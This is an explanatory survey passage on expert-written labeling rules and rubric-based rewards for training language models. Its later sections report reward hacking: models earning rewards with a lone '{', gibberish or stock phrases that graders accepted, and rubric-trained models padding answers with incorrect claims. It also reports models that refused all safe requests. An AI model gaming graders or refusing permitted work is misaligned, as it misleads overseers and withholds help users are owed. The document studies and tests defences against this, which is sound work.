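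Working in stages reduced the amount of computing needed. A small classifier examines every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more computing. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The final version's first stage is a linear probe, a tiny classifier that uses numbers the main model already computed while writing its answer. The whole system uses a fortieth as much computing as the single large classifier the team tried earlier. *Exstill* (2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that the system adds only about 1% to the computing needed.

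These results show that a written list can produce a classifier accurate and efficient enough for a product with a very large number of users. Both generations learned from synthetic data, though, so we can't tell whether it works better than expert labels.

### Letting a language model write the code

A third option keeps the code but has a language model write it. In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked language models for ten short labeling programs per task instead of a label for each example. A label model combines the programs' votes, as it would with rules written by people. For a set of 7,569 medical documents, this approach reduced the cost of using GPT-4 from more than $1,200 to $0.70. The programs run on any computer, give the same labels every time, and can be inspected.

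The table shows how well end models performed after training on each kind of label. The figures are F1 scores for SMS spam and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Rules written by people | GPT-4's programs | GPT-3.5's programs | GPT-3.5 labels every example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | 85 | 89 | 89 | 87 |
| SMS spam | 89 | 93 | 90 | 91 |
| Yelp reviews | 76 | 82 | 57 | 85 |
| Film reviews | 73 | 75 | 66 | 74 |

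GPT-4's programs beat the human rules on all four tasks, by two to six points. GPT-3.5's programs did well on spam, which often contains telltale words, but badly on reviews, where people express the same opinion in many ways. On Yelp, GPT-3.5 scored 28 points higher when it read each review itself. But none of these tasks requires an expert, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model could replace a physician's or a lawyer's rules.

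Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows why someone should read the programs. They asked GPT-4o for code that could tell land birds from waterbirds in photographs. The program labeled the bird a waterbird if the photograph had more blue pixels than green. In the same test, a program by Claude 3 was right 78% of the time on average but only 2% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. A birdwatcher who read GPT-4o's code would see the problem immediately, without labeling any photographs.

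Giving the model more information about the task didn't reliably help. Huang and colleagues tried adding written labeling rules, or five example texts with labels, to the request for programs. With GPT-4, the average score of the combined labels across eight text datasets was 67.9 with the plain request, 67.9 with the rules and 67.4 with the examples. But language models had generated these additions, so they may have contained little information that GPT-4 didn't already have. Testing the value of expert knowledge would require giving the same model an expert's own guidelines, a few of her labels, and then both together.

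### Using labels to filter machine-written rules

EXPONA, a system by Lam and colleagues, uses GPT-4.1 to write keyword programs and also trains small classifiers that label an example only when their confidence is high. It then tests each of these rules on a small set of examples with clean labels and keeps those that perform nearly as well as the best rule of the same kind. Using GPT-4.1 this way costs between half a cent and 13 cents per 1,000 examples.

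Lam and colleagues also trained a model on the labeled set alone, which lets us see what the rules add. The table gives F1 scores for six of the eleven tasks.

| Task | Clean labels | Labels alone | Alchemist's programs | EXPONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | 18 | 71.3 | 82.3 | 87.0 |
| Financial comments | 87 | 50.4 | 54.4 | 61.7 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 241 | 35.5 | 17.8 | 36.5 |
| Voice requests | 337 | 53.3 | 48.3 | 57.5 |
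| Yelp reviews | 570 | 81.7 | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| News topics | 1,800 | 80.5 | 69.3 | 82.7 |

Across all eleven tasks, the average was 72.7 with labels alone, 70.4 with Alchemist's programs and 76.9 with EXPONA. The rules helped most where labels were scarcest, adding 16 points on YouTube spam and 11 on financial comments, but they added at most about four points on the other nine tasks. On the specialist task about chemicals and proteins, Alchemist's programs did far worse than 241 labels, and EXPONA beat the labels by only one point.

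All of these end models were small networks. Zhu and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model with 200 clean labels and no rules, and it scored higher on news topics than EXPONA did with 1,800 clean labels.

Lam and colleagues traced most of EXPONA's mistakes to a shortage of clean labels. For example, EXPONA marked a cheerful comment about rising technology stocks as neutral because most of its rules voted neutral or abstained. With only 18 labels, the estimated accuracy of a rule that labels every example with 80% accuracy has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the filter can't reliably separate good rules from mediocre ones.

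### What the expert saves

Programs could generate rules before language models did. In *AutoWS-Bench-101*, Roberts, Li and colleagues (2022) tested Snuba, a program that builds simple classifiers from 100 labeled examples and uses them as rules. On a basketball dataset, Snuba's rules had an F1 score of 62.6, compared with 43.2 for rules written by people and 65.0 for training on the true labels. Combining both sets of rules gave 61.4, which was no improvement on Snuba's rules alone. This is one dataset, and the result depends heavily on how good the human rules were.

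Roberts and colleagues also had a person decide which automatic rules to keep. Accuracy rose from 80% to 98% on a fluid turbulence task, stayed about the same on handwritten digits, and fell from 60% to 57% on Yelp reviews. But the person saw only each rule's scores on the 100 labels, such as precision and coverage, and not what the rule looked for, so a specialist would have had little to contribute.

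In *Leveraging Organizational Resources to Adapt Models to New Data Modalities*, Suri, Chanda and colleagues (2020) at Google timed human experts and a program writing rules for the same image-classification task. The experts spent seven hours over two weeks. The program took 3.75 hours, and its rules had an F1 score 2.7 points higher.

The program's 3.75 hours were computer time, so the experts saved closer to the full seven hours. However, the program derived its rules from about 18 million text examples that people had already labeled for the same task. At 10 seconds each, that labeling would have taken 50,000 hours. Suri and colleagues still recommended involving people, because automatic rules can be based on features that are irrelevant to the task or that bias the data. They suggested giving experts the automatic rules as a starting point.

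The share of the expert's time this saves depends mostly on how much checking she does. At the Snorkel participants' pace, writing ten rules takes two and a half hours. If reading a machine-written rule takes two minutes, she can read ten in 20 minutes. But checking 59 labels from each rule takes nearly 10 hours either way, so her total falls only from about 12.3 hours to 10.2. If she checks only the combined labels, which takes an hour, her total falls from 3.5 hours to 1.3.

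Some of what the expert knows isn't in any model's training data. A language model can list the symptoms of heart disease, but it can't determine from that data whether one hospital's project counts chest tightness as pain. The clinicians have to decide that and either write it into the policy or show it in their labels.

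## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy expert-written criteria?

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and each one is given a numerical reward. Training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely.

For language models, the reward often comes from human preferences. People mark the better of two answers, and a second model learns from tens of thousands of these labels to predict which answers people prefer. Written criteria can replace many of the labels. An expert lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, and a language model called a grader checks each answer against the list and gives it a score, which is used as the reward.

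### Scoring an answer with a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

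The table applies the rubric for this question to two invented answers. One briefly recommends 150 and warns against correcting the acidity too fast. The other works through the formula in detail and recommends all 780.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Long, dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full dose | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
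| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then reduces the dose for safety | 0.7 | No | First half only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | No | First half only |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria, which is 5.3 here. The safe answer scores 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. A strict grader gives the dangerous answer 1.7/5.3 = 0.32. But a lenient grader that counts the two half-met criteria as met gives it 2.7/5.3 = 0.51, and training would then favor the dangerous answer.

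Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for an overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better than adding up fixed weights, perhaps because the grader can give a dangerous dose more weight than several minor merits.

### From 16 principles to a rubric for every question

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used an early version of this approach in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote 16 general principles about avoiding harm and trained a model at Anthropic in two stages. In the first, the model criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. In the second, it wrote pairs of answers to provocative prompts, and another model chose the less harmful answer in each pair according to one of the principles. The researchers used these choices to train the model that supplied the reward.

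The 16 principles produced 182,831 comparisons, or about 11,400 each. Humans still labeled helpfulness, in 135,296 comparisons. Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. But the test favored the principles, because the older human labels had probably rewarded evasive answers and the crowd workers in the new test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections.

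OpenAI researchers made the criteria more specific. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided the desired behavior into yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or judges the user. The grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

reward = score from the helpfulness model + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

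where each p is one of these probabilities, or a probability computed from several of them, and each w is its weight. A program chose the weights to rank ideal answers above flawed ones in machine-written examples.

Researchers hand-labeled 518 answers to test and improve the grader's instructions, judging every statement separately. With 13 to 18 relevant statements per answer, they would have made about 7,600 judgments, which would take about ten hours at five seconds each.

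The next table shows how experienced researchers rated the trained models. F1 here combines the two percentages.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rules struck the best balance between safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals, but the model trained on human safety labels was the safest. On a public set of unsafe prompts, two other automated tools found about four times as many unsafe answers from the rule-trained model as from the label-trained one. Which model is better depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than an unnecessary refusal.

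The human labels also had a problem that Mu and colleagues discovered only after training. The first model trained on the labels refused every safe request in the test because too few of the labeled examples marked such refusals as bad, and the researchers had to edit the data. A rule against refusing safe requests penalizes each such refusal as it happens. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4.

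Mu and colleagues expected their method to work less well for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay. *Rubrics as Rewards* addresses part of this problem by giving each question its own rubric. It covers about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. The model trained with the best version of the method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a grader's overall ratings without a rubric. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well than using question-specific rubrics.

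Writing a separate rubric for each question saves less expert work than writing rules usually does. The "enlarged heart" rule can label thousands of notes, but the bicarbonate rubric applies to one question. It can be reused only because the model writes many answers to that question. In these experiments, the model wrote 16 answers each time the question came up, and the grader scored all of them with the same rubric.

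### Does an expert have to write the rubric?

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of expert time. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, contains 5,000 conversations and involved 262 physicians across 60 countries. Gunjal and colleagues report that it has 48,000 criteria. If each took two minutes to write, the physicians would have spent 1,600 hours on them.

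Gunjal and colleagues tested whether that effort helps in training. They trained the same small language model in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, then scored each version on 1,000 others using the physicians' rubrics.

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
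| Machine-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Training models with rubrics worked much better than training them to imitate expert answers, though the test was also scored with rubrics, which may have favored the rubric-trained models. Rubrics written by physicians had no clear advantage over rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. Experts might therefore contribute as much by writing good answers for a model to turn into criteria as by writing the criteria themselves.

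In another test by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2%, almost the same as one trained with the physicians' rubrics. This result seems to weaken their conclusion that expert guidance is crucial, although the comparison isn't exact because that test used slightly more training conversations.

Newer systems try to bring machine-written rubrics closer to experts' rubrics. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics per question, keeps the one that best separates good answers from bad, and then adds or removes criteria. Its scores agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% more closely than the best competing method's did. Training with its rubrics also led to 4.5% higher HealthBench performance than training with the strongest competitor's.

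*RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics a model wrote without examples shared little wording with human rubrics and were only moderately similar in meaning. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions made its own more like them. An expert's rubrics could therefore help a model write rubrics for questions the expert never sees.

### How well do graders agree with physicians?

A good rubric is useful only if the grader applies it correctly. HealthBench's developers collected 60,896 physician judgments on whether answers met 34 widely shared criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's grading had an average F1 score of 0.709 against these judgments, where 1 is perfect. The paper repeated the test on a sample and found a score of 0.707.

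Physicians don't fully agree with each other either, and graders seem to come fairly close to that level of agreement. On 52 of the conversations, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) measured scores of 0.667 to 0.674 for its graders against physicians, compared with 0.728 for one physician against another.

How often LLM graders agree with people depends heavily on the type of criterion. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. But *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* found that graders matched people on fewer than half of the criteria in a global-health rubric. Every grader missed all the demographic bias in the answers, and they tended to rate longer answers higher.

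### Why mistakes matter more during training

A fixed dataset contains a rule's mistakes, but the data doesn't change in response to them. In reinforcement learning, the model's new answers depend on which earlier ones received high rewards, so if the grader overrates some kind of bad answer, training can make the model produce it more often.

Suppose a question is so hard that all 16 of a model's answers are wrong, and the grader has a 5% chance of accepting each one. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

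In the training method used in most of these experiments, called GRPO, the size of the push toward or away from an answer depends on

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If one wrong answer gets a reward of 1 and the other fifteen answers get 0, this formula gives about +3.9 for the accepted answer and −0.26 for each of the others. Training therefore reinforces an answer especially strongly when the grader accepts it by a rare mistake. Later training may undo the effect if the mistake was random, but if a certain phrase caused it, the model can use that phrase again, and the grader's error rate rises above 5%.

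Wrongly rejecting good answers is usually less dangerous. If the grader rejects all 16 answers, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Checkers that reject good answers or accept nonsense

Mathematics makes both kinds of mistakes easy to measure because the right answers are known. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested programs that use hand-written rules to compare a model's answer with the correct one. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. A program might not recognize, for example, that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle. The programs rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems and wrote their answers in more varied ways.

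Huang and colleagues then had a small language model review the answers that the rules rejected. A model trained with both the rules and this review averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

They also gave the reviewing model extra training in checking answers. On the answers the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But it worked worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 training steps, rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the answers fell. The model in training had learned to earn rewards with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the reviewing model accepted as correct.

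A different checker, which gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, showed no sign of this problem, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can influence a checker's written reasoning, and that this is less likely to happen when the checker gives its verdict directly.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases caused Llama-3-70B, used as a grader, to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. The rate was 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the figures show how much graders can differ rather than how often current ones fail.

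### When a higher score means a worse answer

Open-ended questions make exploitation harder to notice because a bad answer can still look reasonable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three even stronger models checked the criteria that each grader marked as met.

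Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the grader were wrongly credited, meaning that all three panel models rejected them. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong grader.

In about a third of the mistakes, the grader marked a criterion as met when the answer met only part of it, as in the bicarbonate example. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but both made each kind in similar proportions. An expert can reduce mistakes over partly met criteria by putting only one requirement in each criterion.

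A better grader doesn't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when it could see the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it couldn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

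Criteria that rewarded answers for including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' total weight, while criteria about being correct or avoiding something made up 8.6%. A model can meet more of the first kind by writing longer answers. The trained model's answers did become longer, and they contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this pattern doesn't prove the rubrics' balance caused the decline.

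The training rubrics were machine-written. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, correctness and avoidance made up 22.5% of the weight, which suggests experts may add the most by listing what an answer must not do. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the machine-written warnings about common errors made no difference to their model's score. They suspect that a model has trouble predicting the mistakes that matter most.

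The answers may not have gotten worse. The judges without a rubric were language models, and they may undervalue thoroughness. On HealthBench, the model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended. But HealthBench also mostly rewards answers for what they include, so its scores might not reflect the same problem. Physicians would have to compare the answers without a rubric to settle the question.

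### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Rewriting the criteria is the most direct remedy. Bai and colleagues noticed that too much training made their model harsh or prone to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, but they judged this only by reading examples. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training but did not test this. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

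Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a method that leaves the rubric unchanged. At each step, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria when calculating the reward, so the model couldn't rely on any one of them. A stronger judge not used in training scored the results. The table shows the judge's scores for the largest model, with and without dropping about half the criteria.

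| Questions | Best score, full rubric → half dropped | Average late in training, full rubric → half dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2 → 31.5 | 28.2 → 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 → 69.8 | 50.4 → 57.4 |

Dropping criteria reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, stopping training at the peak would have helped much more, since the full-rubric model was 17 points better then than late in training. Scores from the grader used for the rewards can't be used to find the peak, because they keep rising. Scores from Yang and colleagues' stronger judge can, but that judge costs 20 times as much per answer.

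Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs fewer resources. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrank as the model learned the rubric's requirements. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave graders known biases. Because they knew which bias the model could exploit, they could identify when exploitation started and test whether an automated monitor detected it.

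Judgments that play no part in the reward can also reveal the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues scored their model on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. When they trained it with the weak grader, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. When they used the strong grader, the score kept rising.

A project without such a test could ask its expert to compare answers from before and after training, without telling her which is which. If she preferred the original model's answers at the same rate as the panel, 78.4%, she would have about a 96% chance of choosing them at least 20 times in 30 comparisons. If the two models were equally good, that chance would be 5%. The 30 comparisons would take two and a half hours at five minutes each. She wouldn't need to anticipate the problem, as she would to write a criterion against it.

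### Anthropic's move from rules to reasons

Even a longer list of criteria can't cover every situation. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles for its AI model Claude with a document that explains why Claude should act in certain ways. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move away from training Claude to follow a simple list. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one of the main reasons was that Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to new situations.

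According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic still uses the document directly in training, to create examples and rank answers. The document also keeps some firm rules, including a ban on helping with biological weapons. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic says this is because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) applies to the company's general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

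Mu and colleagues objected that general principles leave a model too much discretion to decide what counts as harmful, and found that graders were more accurate on narrow yes-or-no questions. But a narrow criterion gives no guidance on cases its author didn't foresee, while an explanation might. Anthropic's change doesn't show that explanations produce better behavior. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models on each kind of document. Either way, it makes sense to keep firm rules for a few dangerous cases, where one wrong judgment could do more harm than many unnecessary refusals.
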